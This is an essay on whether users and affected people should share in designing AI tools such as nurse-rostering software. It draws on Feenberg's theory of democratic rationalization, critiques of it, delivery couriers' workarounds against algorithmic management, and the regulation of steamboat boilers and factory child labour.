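# Democratic technology design: should users help shape AI tools, or is efficiency enough?

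## What choices go into an AI tool, and who makes them?

Democratic technology design is the idea that people who use a technology, or whose lives it changes, should share in the decisions about how it works. Its best-known roots are in 1970s Scandinavia, where trade unions and researchers ran joint projects to give workers some influence over the machines and computers entering their workplaces. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea's history from those projects to the present. The question of who should share in these decisions has returned with AI tools, which are products or systems that use machine learning to do or support a task. A program that draws up nurses' shifts is a better first example than the more familiar chatbot, because almost every choice in it is easy to see and nurses have to work the shifts it assigns.

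A hospital ward needs enough nurses with the right skills at every hour. Head nurses have traditionally drawn up the roster by hand. A rostering program starts with rules that every roster must obey, such as minimum rest between shifts, and wishes that a roster should meet if possible. It adds a penalty for each unmet wish and searches for the roster with the lowest total penalty. Machine learning can supply predictions for this search. Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems*, mention models that use past data to predict which shifts people will want. At a teaching hospital in Taiwan, Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, used a model that predicts how heavy a workload each nurse can carry.

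As Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, a set of acceptable rosters remains after the law and the budget have ruled out the impossible ones, and each has different consequences for particular people. A human planner then picks one that seems fair enough. When a program makes the roster, people make much of that choice in advance, when they decide how it will score rosters.

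### From the first idea to the off switch

The first choice is whether to have the program at all. Normally, a software firm's managers decide to build it because they see a market, and a hospital's executives sign the contract, though the ward's staff and patients live with the decision. *Appendix A*, a list of roles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assigns buying to people with financial, legal or policy authority. The executives could instead spend the money on another nurse or let nurses write their own rosters together, as some wards do. *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* (Gerlach, Renggli and colleagues, 2025) reports that under this practice colleagues' wishes clash and people avoid the unpopular shifts.

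Then someone has to decide what is wrong with the present rosters, such as whether they are too slow to produce, unfair or exhausting. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese system whose engineers started from the time and effort that head nurses spent on planning. (The system searches with logical rules and does not learn from data, so it is an AI tool only in a loose sense, but its makers faced the same decisions.) In the Swiss focus groups that Gerlach and colleagues ran, nurse leaders talked mostly about efficient operation, and nurses about recovery and life at home. Managers usually write the specification, so a new tool may speed up planning but leave nurses with equally exhausting rosters.

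Developers and the hospital's information staff usually decide which data the program uses. The Taiwanese program scores each nurse on "professionalism", with performance reviews weighted most heavily, and on fatigue, which it calculates from overtime, night shifts and similar records. Neither score accounts for a nurse's sick parent. Adding such facts would help a program judge need, but Uhde and colleagues heard from nurses who did not want to explain to everyone why they needed a shift off, so either choice has a drawback for nurses. Even a plain label can obscure a choice about whose wishes count. In the rostering problem used as a test case in *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships* (2025), every combination of nurse, day and shift has "preference" values, which may represent the wishes of the nurse, the hospital, the patients or some mixture.

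An AI system's objective is the quantity it is built or trained to increase or reduce. For a roster, this is often a weighted sum, and the weights set how many staff wishes it is worth refusing to spread night shifts more evenly. An even spread is only one idea of fairness. Uhde and colleagues distinguish giving everyone the same, giving priority to whoever needs the day most, and rewarding those who have put in more. They add that developers often decide which idea a system will follow. In Taiwan, four nurse managers and two specialists in clinical computing agreed on the weights, and nurses in eight departments worked the resulting shifts. Shia and colleagues themselves describe choosing the weights as "inherently value-laden".

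Efficiency also depends on what somebody has chosen to count, because it means valued output per unit of valued input. A program that finishes in minutes looks highly efficient if the input is planners' hours, but another program may be more efficient if the input is nights of broken sleep.

Whoever tests the program decides what counts as success. In Yamanashi, this was at first the head nurse of one ward, who checked a draft roster every four weeks for anything unacceptable or unnatural. The engineers revised the rules after each check, and the process continued for about a year. Shia and colleagues used planning time, errors and staff satisfaction as their main measures and also tracked how evenly the undesirable shifts were distributed. They did not measure patient outcomes such as falls or medication errors. Patients, who could be harmed by that omission, had no part in choosing the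 measures.

Managers decide where the program runs, and a rule that suits one place can be wrong for another. Yamanashi's intensive care unit lets staff work six days in a row, but new recruits only five. Other wards rank their priorities differently. Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model trained on hospital data is not necessarily fair in home care.

The last choice is who can overrule the program or switch it off. A head nurse in Yamanashi can pause the search, change a shift, lock it in place, or clear part of the month and start again. The system also has a setting that lets the search break rules it normally treats as fixed, for months when the ward has too few staff to satisfy them all. Staff nurses have none of these controls, but they can complain or look for a colleague willing to swap shifts.

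European law will soon apply to this last decision. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties that the EU's AI Act places on organisations using "high-risk" AI, a class that includes some systems for managing workers. They must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, and must suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines one. An employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. The Article does not give workers the power to refuse it, although national law may. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the group of uses that covers employment, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

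### Users, customers and the people affected

A user is a person who operates an AI tool, by choice or because an employer or agency requires it. On the ward, the main user is the head nurse, though staff nurses also use the program a little, to request leave. Affected people are everyone whose life a tool changes, whether or not they use it, including the staff nurses, their families and the patients. NIST makes a similar distinction and notes that affected people need not interact with the system at all. The customer is the hospital.

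People often shift between these groups when they talk about "what users want," and the difference matters. A hospital could consult all its head nurses without hearing from anyone who works nights. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) argue in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* that calls for participation often stop at end users and others with a direct tie to the system, leaving out people such as the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI, or anyone whose online posts have become training data.

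### Observed, consulted, deciding, refusing

People can have a part in the design of a tool in very different ways, and the single word "involved" covers all of them.

Developers can observe people without asking them anything. Developers trained the Taiwanese model on records of what nurses had done in earlier quarters. Those records shaped the program, but the nurses did not choose how the developers would interpret them.

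Consultation asks people for their views but leaves the decision to someone else. A test task in *MAPLE* (2026), a project on AI planning, shows how little influence this can give them. The planner must build a week's roster and then adjust it as instructions arrive. One instruction raises the fairness penalty by eight because fairness has become more important "after a staff survey". The scenario is invented but familiar. Staff answer a survey, and somebody else decides how much their answers should change the penalty.

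When nurses decide jointly, they hold a share of the decision itself, so the weights do not change until their side has agreed or at least voted. A veto is the power to block a decision. It can be very strong, but it always works in only one direction, because a staff body can use it to keep a bad program off the ward but not to get a good one built.

Co-design, or participatory design, refers to methods that give users or affected people a share in design decisions, beyond observing or surveying them. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two terms because participatory design aims to challenge who holds power, while co-design usually has no such political aim. For the question of who decides, they can be treated as one. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) sets a usable minimum standard. A project counts as participatory only if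 it has a documented way for people to influence decisions, from defining the problem through to oversight, so user testing alone does not qualify. Shia and colleagues use the label more loosely, describing collaboration between four managers and two computing specialists as "co-design". The word is not entirely wrong, since managers do operate the program, but none of the six represented the staff nurses.

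*A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) provides the usual way to rank such differences. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in its programmes for poor city neighbourhoods. Her ladder has eight rungs, and the higher the rung, the more power citizens have over the outcome. On the two lowest, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people round or to "cure" them. Arnstein calls the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because people may hear, speak and even advise while officials keep the right to decide. Citizens have power of their own only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

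Observation falls below the middle of Arnstein's ladder because nobody has asked the people observed for their views. Surveys belong on the consultation rung, and joint decisions begin at partnership. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which applies the ladder to AI, also places user surveys and one-off consultations in the tokenistic middle. Arnstein objected that people often answer surveys without knowing their options. Poor mothers kept telling interviewers that they wanted small playgrounds, but most didn't know what else was possible. She thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was an option. A survey that asks nurses to choose between fewer night shifts and more free weekends has the same weakness if the hospital has already bought the program.

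The Taiwanese hospital also has an oversight committee, which reviews alerts about unfair rosters. One of its thirteen members is an elected nurse. She can persuade the others, but they can outvote her, which is close to what Arnstein meant by placation.

Tokenism is a harsh word for some of what happens on the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder. Staff nurses in Yamanashi complained about punishing shift patterns and an uneven spread of nights and days off, and the engineers responded with new rules, one of which puts rest days next to requested leave. Consultation changed the program, but the nurses had no assurance that it would. Arnstein also knew that her scheme was crude. She wrote that real life might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. Nurses differ among themselves too. One told Uhde and colleagues how it felt to hear that she could easily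 work twelve or thirteen days in a row because she was young and had no other obligations. Giving nurses a share of the decision therefore leaves open which nurses would have it.

### The dispute

The serious case for efficiency is that competent designers should find out what people need, build the tool that performs best on measures anyone can check, stay within the law, and let customers choose among the results. Hardly anyone argues explicitly that efficiency alone should settle how AI tools work. On this view, designers still interview users, watch them work and test prototypes on them, and a hospital has good reason to replace a rostering program that drives nurses away. Users' knowledge serves as evidence for the design, but the decisions stay with people who have the skill to make them and who are accountable if the tool fails.

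The other side holds that this leaves out the say that people are owed. Elmqvist and colleagues argue that people who work with an AI system, or whose lives it affects, are entitled to a voice at every stage, from the first idea and the training to its use and later changes. Supporters of this view can still think that measurement is useful and designers are competent, but they want affected people to help choose what the designers measure and decide whether to build the system.

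Much of the disagreement is about who counts as the customer. Shoppers usually use the products they choose, but a hospital chooses the tools its nurses work with, and a nurse can only choose differently by finding another job. Those who think efficiency is enough can reply that the risk of losing nurses puts real pressure on hospitals, especially where nurses are scarce. Their opponents think this is a poor substitute for consulting nurses, and would rather give nurses a vote than only consult them.

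Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, has given the most developed theory in favor of user participation in design. He argues that efficiency never fully determines how a technology is designed, so the people who live with it should share in the choice.

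## How can the design of a machine be political?

In *Democratic Rationalization*, Feenberg thinks that corporate and military leaders, engineers and physicians have far more control than elected governments over how cities grow, which inventions reach people, and what happens to people as employees and patients. The essay grew out of a 1991 talk. Socialists had by then been demanding democracy at work for more than a century, and he wanted to know why they had achieved so little.

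Most people believed that modern technology requires bosses, so a democratic factory would soon go bankrupt. A smaller group of radicals blamed the political victory of capitalist and communist elites, and thought the same equipment would run just as well under democratic control. Feenberg agrees with the radicals that the cause was political, but he thinks the winners also shaped the machines, so a democratic society would need different technology as well as different people in charge.

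Defending that amendment requires showing that another technology was available and that power influenced the choice.

### One track or several

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society follows. Feenberg finds two claims in it, that technical progress follows a single series of necessary stages and that social institutions must adapt to whatever their technical base requires. A hospital director relies on both when telling nurses that software will soon write every roster and that the ward must get used to it.

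Feenberg grants part of the claim about the track. Technology does move from lower to higher levels of development, and a person can believe this without being a determinist. He denies that there is only one way up. If there are several, the demand that society adapt loses much of its force, because people can ask for machines of another kind. (He also points to child labour, which British factory owners in 1844 defended as a requirement of their machines, and which industry survived losing.)

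Feenberg bases his claim that technology can develop along several routes on constructivism, a school in the sociology of science and technology. Constructivists hold that technical criteria alone do not determine a design. Engineers can usually find more workable solutions than they need, and social groups make the final choice among them. People also tend to redefine the problem while it is being solved. Feenberg considers this second point more conclusive, though harder to see.

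Feenberg illustrates this with the early bicycle, as studied by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. The word "bicycle" originally covered two different machines. Sportsmen rode one with a very high front wheel, which they needed at the time to reach high speeds but which made it unstable. Other people wanted a means of transport, and the "safety" bicycle, with wheels of equal size, gave them a steadier and duller ride. The two were in use together for years, and Feenberg insists that neither was a stage in the other's development, even though the high wheeler now looks like a clumsy ancestor of today's bicycle. Pinch and Bijker call this openness "interpretative flexibility". As long as people disagreed about what a bicycle was for, no test could show which one was better, because the high wheeler would have won a race but been worse for a trip to the shops.

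The safety bicycle eventually won, and for the next hundred years designers improved it instead of the high wheeler. This helps explain why the winner of such a contest nearly always looks inevitable afterwards.

The bicycle example does not fully support Feenberg's argument, though. He says the big wheel was necessary for speed "at the time", so presumably engineers later found other ways to go fast, and a determinist could argue that the two designs converged for sound technical reasons. Some technologies may also leave less room for choice than others. Even where underdetermination leaves a wide choice of designs, fashion or luck, rather than power, could decide which one people build. In *Critical Constructivism*, a later restatement of his views, Feenberg complains that constructivists have trouble explaining why some groups have so much more influence than others. To explain this, he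 returns to an older argument about factories.

### Control of nature and control of people

The German sociologist Max Weber used the word "rationalization" for the growing role of calculation and control in social life, which he thought led to an "iron cage" of bureaucracy. He believed people could protest against it only by appealing to something irrational. Feenberg agrees that technical decisions mostly have rational grounds, and he has little sympathy for back-to-nature movements. But he rejects the idea that a rationally organised society must concentrate control among a few people.

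His reason comes from Herbert Marcuse, the philosopher who supervised his doctorate. Marcuse belonged to the Frankfurt School, a group of German thinkers who combined Marx's account of capitalism with Weber's account of rationalization. He objected that Weber had conflated the control of nature, which people in every society attempt, with management's control of workers, which belongs to the wage system. Under that system, workers have no immediate interest in output because their pay does not essentially depend on the firm's income, so somebody has to keep them working. Overseers did this at first, and machines were later used for part of the job.

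Feenberg's example is the assembly line, which sets the pace of work and splits it into tasks that need little skill. Managers had long wanted both. The line raises productivity, but according to Feenberg it does this by increasing control. He thinks that in an economy of workers' cooperatives, whose members would impose more of their own discipline, nobody would see the line as an advance and people would look for other ways to raise productivity.

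This thought experiment probably goes too far. A moving line also saves workers a lot of carrying by bringing parts to them, and the members of a cooperative might like that as much as any factory owner. A safer claim is that an owner values the line partly because it replaces supervision, and that a workforce that needed less supervision would value it less and might build it differently. This claim is enough to support Feenberg's argument, because it makes the merit of a machine depend partly on who is working for whom. Similarly, any ward would welcome a rostering program's help with the arithmetic, but a hospital may also like the program because nurses find it harder to dispute a roster made by software than one made by a head nurse.

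Critics can object that firms no longer design machinery mainly to remove skill from work. Feenberg replies that the assembly line was only one example of his broader concern, a general pattern of development that concentrates power in a managerial elite.

The Soviet Union is a more awkward case for Feenberg. If hierarchy in the factory came from capitalism, a country that had abolished capitalism should have developed something else, yet Soviet managers also ran their factories from above. Feenberg argues that the Soviets adopted Western machines and management methods instead of developing their own, and that the hierarchy came with them. The history fits this explanation, but it fits the opposing view equally well, that large-scale industry needs hierarchy whoever owns it. Telling the two apart would require an industrial society that had developed its technology independently of capitalism,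 and by Feenberg's own account the Soviet Union had not.

### How a neutral system can favour its managers

Engineers can build a biased system in good faith. Graeme Kirkpatrick's *Technical politics* (2020), a book on Feenberg's work, explains how Feenberg separates this "formal bias" from prejudice. A rule that forbids women to own property is openly prejudiced. Formal bias arises when designers aim at efficiency and wish no one harm, but their system still keeps favouring the same group once it is used in a particular society. Sometimes the unfairness is part of the design, as with a pavement too narrow for wheelchairs. In other cases it appears only when people move a system from a setting it suits to one it doesn't. For example, a scheduling model trained on hospital data might treat home-care staff unfairly.

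Feenberg mainly has managers in mind, who gain "operational autonomy", the freedom to run an organisation without answering to the people their decisions affect. He traces this freedom to the structure of the firm. Shareholders and boards usually leave managers alone if they meet their financial targets, and a firm has only legal duties to its workers and neighbours. Managers then choose the technology, and what seems sensible to them tends to preserve their freedom. This doesn't require a conspiracy, because only a limited number of solutions look workable from a manager's position. Managers have no reason to consider others that might suit the staff better and would work if the staff were in control.

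Feenberg describes two alternatives to control from above. In control from below, workers choose whoever coordinates their work. Under collegial control, skilled staff keep considerable independence and a formal right to advise, as teachers did before administrators began to run schools by test scores and rankings. Wards where nurses write their rosters together are close to the collegial type. Software for such a ward would have to help nurses see one another's requests and negotiate over them, whereas the program at the Yamanashi hospital gives its controls to the head nurse. Both kinds are technically possible, but hospital managers would find it easier to imagine buying the kind that the head nurse controls.

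Feenberg makes the same argument about the internet. He says that after a few large corporations came to dominate it, a series of technical innovations for harvesting personal data followed, and he attributes the spread of surveillance and targeted advertising directly to corporate control. The internet had earlier worked with a more decentralised structure, and privacy advocates would like to return to it.

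Kirkpatrick thinks Feenberg's definition of formal bias is too narrow. His best example is the "mosquito", a device that British property owners have used to drive away teenagers. It emits an uncomfortable sound that only people under about eighteen can hear. Its makers meant to target one group, so their intention was not neutral, and Kirkpatrick doubts that it gives anybody much additional power, yet it is plainly biased. He also cites Cynthia Cockburn's research on nineteenth-century print works, where unions and managers agreed to keep some machinery needlessly heavy. Women were not allowed to work with machines above a certain weight, so the better-paid jobs stayed with men.

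Both cases count against the definition, and Feenberg would do better to treat neutral intentions as one source of bias among several. But they do little to weaken his larger claim. A printing press made heavy to exclude women is, if anything, a clearer example of politics in design than the assembly line.

### The technical code

According to Feenberg, executives' preferences shape machines and software through the technical code, the rule by which social values and interests become part of what counts as a proper design. Some of a code is written down, like the safety standards for steamboat boilers. The rest consists of assumptions that engineers learn along with their trade. Because engineers receive the code as a thickness, a material or a default setting, it does not look like anyone's opinion.

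For Kirkpatrick, the metaphor of a code has several meanings. The code is a rule for choosing designs that preserve managers' autonomy. It is also a set of signals, because a device has to show people what it is for and draw them into using it as intended. More broadly, it affects what people are prepared to recognise as a technical matter.

Rostering programs probably treat legal rest periods as fixed rules and nurses' wishes as preferences that only carry a penalty when they are not met. A developer could instead make a promised weekend off a fixed rule and attach penalties to the hospital's preferences. That program would be just as sound mathematically, though it might fail to find a roster more often, and many hospitals would probably find it a strange product.

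Feenberg also has a theory of how the social gets into the technical, which has given him a lot of trouble. He explains it with lumber. To make lumber, people take a tree out of its surroundings and strip away what they do not need, such as the branches and bark. He used to call this "primary instrumentalization". People also fit the product into a social world, which he used to call "secondary instrumentalization". Builders want boards of a certain width and thickness, the law has its own requirements, and only wood that meets them counts as lumber.

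Feenberg meant the primary and secondary instrumentalizations to be aspects of a single process, which only analysis can separate. The builders' measurements and the legal requirements, for example, determine from the start which trees people cut down. Readers assumed instead that the primary part came first and that a neutral technical core gained social meaning later. He admits that his early work encouraged this mistake, because he had written that capitalism eliminates secondary instrumentalizations, when it removes many traditional ones and replaces them with new ones. In 2017 he renamed the pair "causal functionalization" and "cultural functionalization", and he says he does not yet know whether this will end the confusion.

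The Taiwanese rostering program reduces a nurse's recent working life to overtime, night shifts and similar records. Nobody could have decided what to keep without some prior idea of what a good roster is. If Feenberg is right, developers cannot build the technical part of such a tool first and ask nurses about their values later, because by then they have already made many of the choices the nurses might have wanted to discuss.

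### Is technical thinking itself at fault?

Some philosophers would regard a better rostering program as beside the point. Martin Heidegger, in Germany, and Jacques Ellul, in France, thought the fault lay in technical thinking itself. Heidegger argued that modern technology replaces things that people respect for their own sake with mere resources. Ellul thought that people had become objects of technique, absorbed into a mechanism of their own making. If they are right, it matters little who designs the program, because even a committee of nurses would still be turning nurses into fatigue scores.

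Feenberg's strongest reply to these critics seems to be the historical one. He argues that they mistake the technology of the modern West for technology in general. People reduced things to raw materials, measured, planned and controlled one another's labour long before the modern age, but only in the modern age did these activities become so central. In earlier times a trade was also a vocation and a way of life, and members of a guild managed their work as colleagues. Capitalist management pushed those features to the margins, and he sees no reason why a different society could not recover them in some new form.

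Feenberg also complains that Heidegger's theory is too abstract to distinguish between very different things. In a 1949 lecture, Heidegger called mechanised agriculture "in essence the same" as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. A theory too abstract to separate those two will not help anyone choose between two designs. Heidegger hoped for a "free relation" to technology, but he rejected a return to older techniques and had no better ones to propose. Feenberg therefore thinks Heidegger was only asking for a new attitude toward the same machines. But Heidegger once described a highway bridge as gathering together the different parts of life around it. Feenberg takes this as a hint that modern technology could do more of the same, for example through production methods that protect workers' health and make use of their intelligence.

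Part of the pessimists' objection still holds. Even Feenberg thinks that every technical act takes something out of its context. The designer of a rostering program that allows for nurses' tiredness has to turn it into something a computer can count, and some nurses may object to the counting itself. Helping to design the program would not remove that loss. But with enough power, the nurses could limit what the program counts or keep it off the ward, which would be more than a change of attitude.

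### The Minitel and the AIDS trials

Feenberg calls his alternative "democratic rationalization", a phrase Weber would have thought a contradiction in terms. It refers to changes in technology, won by the people subject to it, that give more people control over it while keeping it workable. Feenberg does not think this is mainly a question of legal rights. Laws may later confirm these gains, but he expects them to be hollow unless they grow out of the experience of people who have resisted.

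Feenberg says the process almost always starts after a technology is in use, when something goes wrong and the people affected discover that they share a problem. In Flint, Michigan, residents noticed the colour and smell of their water, and a scientist who was helping them tested it and found lead. To a chemist lead is an element with a certain atomic weight, but to the residents it was also a threat to their children's brains and a symptom of racial discrimination. Feenberg calls the necessary next step "translation". The public states its grievance in a mix of everyday and technical language, and experts, whose role Feenberg wants to keep, turn that into specifications for a changed system.

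Feenberg returns most often to two cases, one French and one medical. The French telephone company set up Teletel to give its subscribers access to databases. By Feenberg's account, the company feared that people would reject anything resembling office equipment, so it designed a terminal, the Minitel, to look and feel like an accessory to the home telephone. Some users concluded that anything so like a telephone should let them reach other people. Many were soon using it mainly for anonymous chat, in search of amusement, companionship and sex, although the engineers had intended to improve the flow of information in French society.

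The users changed what the network was for, and they changed the public's idea of a computer from a calculating device for professionals to a way of meeting people. They did not change who owned the network, and chatting on it gave them no vote on how the company ran it. This is consistent with Feenberg's view that such struggles are over the design of everyday life, not wealth or administrative power.

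With AIDS, the issue was access to experimental treatment. Doctors had kept patients out of most trials because of a paternalistic concern for their welfare, but for people with an incurable disease, a trial was one of the few ways medicine could still care for them. Many AIDS patients also had an unusual resource in the social networks that had already mobilised for gay rights. They challenged the medical system together instead of submitting to it individually. Kirkpatrick adds that they campaigned to change drug-testing rules so that they could join trials and get the medicines sooner.

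They won earlier access and a say in how much risk they would run, but they did not take over the laboratories or the drug companies, and new medicines still had to go through trials. Feenberg presents the outcome as a recovery of medicine's caring side, and says less about the risks. An unproven drug may do nothing or do harm, which is why doctors had been cautious.

Both stories show that a technology can still change after its makers think it is finished. They give weaker support for involving users from the start. The telephone company did not invite subscribers to help design the Minitel, and if it had asked them what they wanted from a database terminal, they might well have said better databases. As with the bicycle, people sometimes find out what a machine is for by using it, so a designer who wants to learn from users may have to leave them something to alter. It is unclear whether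 such changes are democratic, since nobody voted on them.

### Does resistance add up?

Kirkpatrick admires the idea of the technical code but thinks Feenberg reduces it to a two-sided conflict between democratic users and the managers and experts. In his view, this account no longer fits digital technology. People trust their phones, play with them and adapt them to their own tastes, so the code now carries many values, including play and learning as well as control. Defying the experts therefore does not guarantee improvement. Kirkpatrick suggests, for example, that people who defy them by refusing vaccines may have helped to bring back measles.

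Kirkpatrick applies the same doubt to Feenberg's favourite examples. Patient activism shortened the testing of new drugs and saved lives, but he questions whether it contributed to progress in any wider sense. Hackers turned computer networks into a way for ordinary people to express themselves, but informal hierarchies also grew up around hacking and gaming, and their members often exclude outsiders aggressively. Kirkpatrick is also concerned about people who never join a dispute over design. Some, many of them women, decide early in life that technology is not for them. Theorists who look for politics in acts of resistance will tend to overlook these people.

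Feenberg has answered the general complaint about two sides, which other critics have also made. He says that power still matters even though experts and the public talk to each other, and he names Exxon, Volkswagen and Boeing among the businesses that have profited from their autonomy at the public's expense. He concedes that democratic publics have made bad decisions, citing the anti-vaccination movement. He still prefers democracy in technology, as in politics, because of the historical record of the alternative.

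On a hospital ward, both men would have a point, because the head nurse has controls that the staff nurses lack and the staff nurses disagree about what is fair. Kirkpatrick's doubt about progress is harder to answer. Feenberg reasons that each new constraint on business takes away a little of its operational autonomy, and that enough of them would eventually produce a democratic technical system. This works only if managers do not win the autonomy back.

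Food delivery is a good place to check that assumption because an algorithm does much of the managing. It offers orders to couriers, calculates their fees and tracks them by GPS, and some couriers have learned to trick it. Most research on this has relied on what couriers say. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) instead interviewed managers, holding 37 interviews with 17 current and former platform managers between July 2023 and April 2024. The managers had between them worked for ten food and grocery delivery companies.

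The managers described many ingenious tricks that couriers used. Couriers repeatedly turned down offers, hoping the system would raise the fee. They faked their locations and opened duplicate accounts. Some placed orders through a restaurant that cooperated with them, collected the food and cancelled, then took a share of the compensation the platform owed the restaurant. Others marked undelivered meals as delivered. Managers often discovered these tricks by luck, when they noticed an odd pattern in the data, sometimes a week or two late.

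The companies then adapted. One capped the fee for an order at £45, and if couriers kept refusing it for more than fifteen minutes, the customer got a message that no riders were available. The same company introduced a two-digit code to confirm each handover, after which false deliveries fell considerably. A manager at another firm compared the situation to cat and mouse. Strikes seem to have worried the managers less than one might expect. One put the loss from a strike just before Valentine's Day at about "13k" and called it peanuts, but thought strikes could hurt a company's standing with investors.

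Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that couriers unwittingly help to build the system that controls them, because platforms close the gaps that couriers find. They cite a similar, older case from Orlikowski's 1992 study of a software consulting firm. Consultants there worked around programming tools that they found too restrictive, and the firm modified the tools, but the modified versions also became fixed and governed the work of newer consultants. Dasgupta and colleagues expect the room for using a platform's technology in unintended ways to shrink as the company keeps adjusting it. That room is much the same as the flexibility Pinch and Bijker found in the bicycle, but couriers have less of it because a platform can change its app for all of them at once, whereas a manufacturer could not alter a bicycle it had already sold.

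Interviews with managers cannot show how couriers fared overall. Couriers who earned higher fees for a few months before the ceiling took effect kept that money. Resistance can also hurt other users directly, however the company responds. One manager said that when somebody games the system, somebody else loses out. Managers have an interest in believing this, but it may well be true. Customers are users too, and those whose orders had never arrived presumably liked the handover code. Not everybody can resist to the same degree. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* criticises earlier studies for assuming that such tactics are equally available to all platform workers.

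Feenberg could fairly say that little of this is democratic rationalization. He means public demands that experts turn into new designs, and a courier with a fake GPS signal is making no demand and needs the trick to stay secret. The AIDS patients wanted their grievance heard as widely as possible, and they got the rules changed. The Minitel is a harder comparison, since its users made no demands either, and their success seems to have depended on the telephone company's willingness to let them carry on. The couriers, by contrast, could push up their fees for a while by refusing cheap orders, but they had no agreement about how the app would set fees, so nothing stopped the company from adding a ceiling.

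## Is efficiency a neutral standard for choosing a design?

The delivery company that capped its couriers' fees could defend the cap on the grounds that it made deliveries cheaper. A hospital can defend its rostering program in a similar way. Feenberg denies that such measures of efficiency are neutral. If they were, couriers and nurses would have little left to argue about, because someone could measure the possible designs and pick the best. He calls his view "the social relativity of efficiency" and applies it mainly to environmental disputes, in which economists and businessmen often say that cleaner air will bring inflation and unemployment.

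He does not number his steps, but the argument amounts to this:

1. People calculate efficiency against standards that they treat as fixed, such as how strong a boiler has to be.
2. Those standards came out of earlier struggles over what people value.
3. Once a struggle is over, the cost of meeting the standard disappears from the accounts, and nobody compares it with the benefit any more.
4. So a calculation of this kind cannot tell anyone whether a proposal to change the standards is a good one.

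Efficiency can still guide design choices under this conclusion. A boilermaker can look for the cheapest boiler that meets the code. Step 4 also doesn't rule out a wider calculation that compares the standards themselves. Feenberg admits that in theory someone could take any machine apart and explain each piece by the goal it serves, though he says that in practice nobody is interested. Anyone who tried would also have to decide what safety is worth, which is what the original struggle was about.

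### Bursting boilers

Feenberg's main example is the steamboat, which was about as important in early nineteenth-century America as the car or the airliner is now. Boilers often blew up when they had weakened with age or crews pushed them too hard. After several deadly accidents in 1816, the city of Philadelphia asked experts how to design safer ones. The city's Franklin Institute, which promoted applied science, later studied the problem rigorously and sent Congress its recommendations. Boilermakers and steamboat owners resisted a compulsory code, and Congress hesitated to interfere with private property. It passed no effective law until 1852. By Feenberg's count, steamboat accidents killed 5,000 people in the meantime.

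Feenberg asks whether the number of people hurt in steamboat boiler accidents was many or few. More and more passengers bought tickets, which the owners took as a sign of confidence, and they objected to the cost of safer designs. But politicians also won votes by demanding safety. When the law finally required thicker walls and safety valves, the accident rate fell dramatically. Feenberg thinks the market and the voters would each have arrived at a "proper" boiler, though not the same one. Once the code was in force, people no longer counted thicker walls as a cost of safety. Using thinner iron to save money had been a trade-off for owners to make, and it was now a crime.

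Economic historians have since re-examined the figures and found a more complicated story. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) compared the number of explosions on the western rivers with the distance that passengers and crews travelled. There was one explosion for about every 13 million person-miles in 1825, and one for every 179 million in 1851, the year before the law. The number of explosions still rose, from four to ten, because people were travelling some 36 times as far. Newspaper readers would have seen more disasters even as each journey became much safer.

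Much of this improvement came from boatbuilders and mechanics. Crews liked to keep up steam at the dock to save time, but the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. A separate pump, known as the "doctor", kept the water flowing while the boat stood still and came into wide use shortly before 1852.

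The 1852 Act also made a difference. An 1838 Act had given inspectors no criteria and left them dependent on a five-dollar fee from the owner of each boiler they inspected. Langlois and colleagues found that it had no measurable effect. The 1852 Act required a yearly test at one and a half times the boiler's working pressure. Over the next eight years, explosions per mile averaged a little more than a third of the rate expected from the earlier trend, although the gap had narrowed by 1860. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government may have done even more for safety by paying for research on boilers and spreading the results.

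Feenberg's death toll also looks a little high. Langlois and colleagues cite an estimate of 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848, and their own figures imply about 530 more on the western rivers from 1849 to 1851. The encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act. These add up to about 4,500. The other 500 in Feenberg's count may have died in explosions on other waters between 1849 and 1851, or in other accidents such as fires and sinkings.

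So boilers became less dangerous before politicians stepped in, though a reader of Feenberg might suppose otherwise. His argument requires only that people disagreed about how much safety was enough, and they did. No engineer could have worked out from the explosion rate whether the boats of 1851 were safe enough to leave alone.

### Children in the mills

Feenberg's other case is the debate on the Factory Bill of 1844. Lord Ashley, the chief advocate of regulation, told Parliament that improvements in machinery tended to replace grown men with women and children, and asked what this would do to future generations. Factory owners answered that it was inefficient to give adults work that children did as well or better. They predicted poverty, unemployment and the loss of foreign trade. Sir James Graham, who put their case, argued that shorter hours for women and children would conflict with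 the period over which owners wrote off the cost of their machines. He and his allies thought regulation rested on a "false principle of humanity".

Feenberg says that the regulators won and none of this happened. Factory work grew more intense, in ways that would not have suited children anyway. Children went to school and later entered the factories with more skill and discipline, and engineers began to design machines for these workers. Nobody now counts the loss of child labor as a cost of making cloth.

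(Ashley's speech is awkward for anyone who wants the reformers to have been simply right. He was also outraged that factory women were forming clubs, taking men's places and meeting to drink and smoke. A standard that comes out of politics can carry bad values as easily as good ones.)

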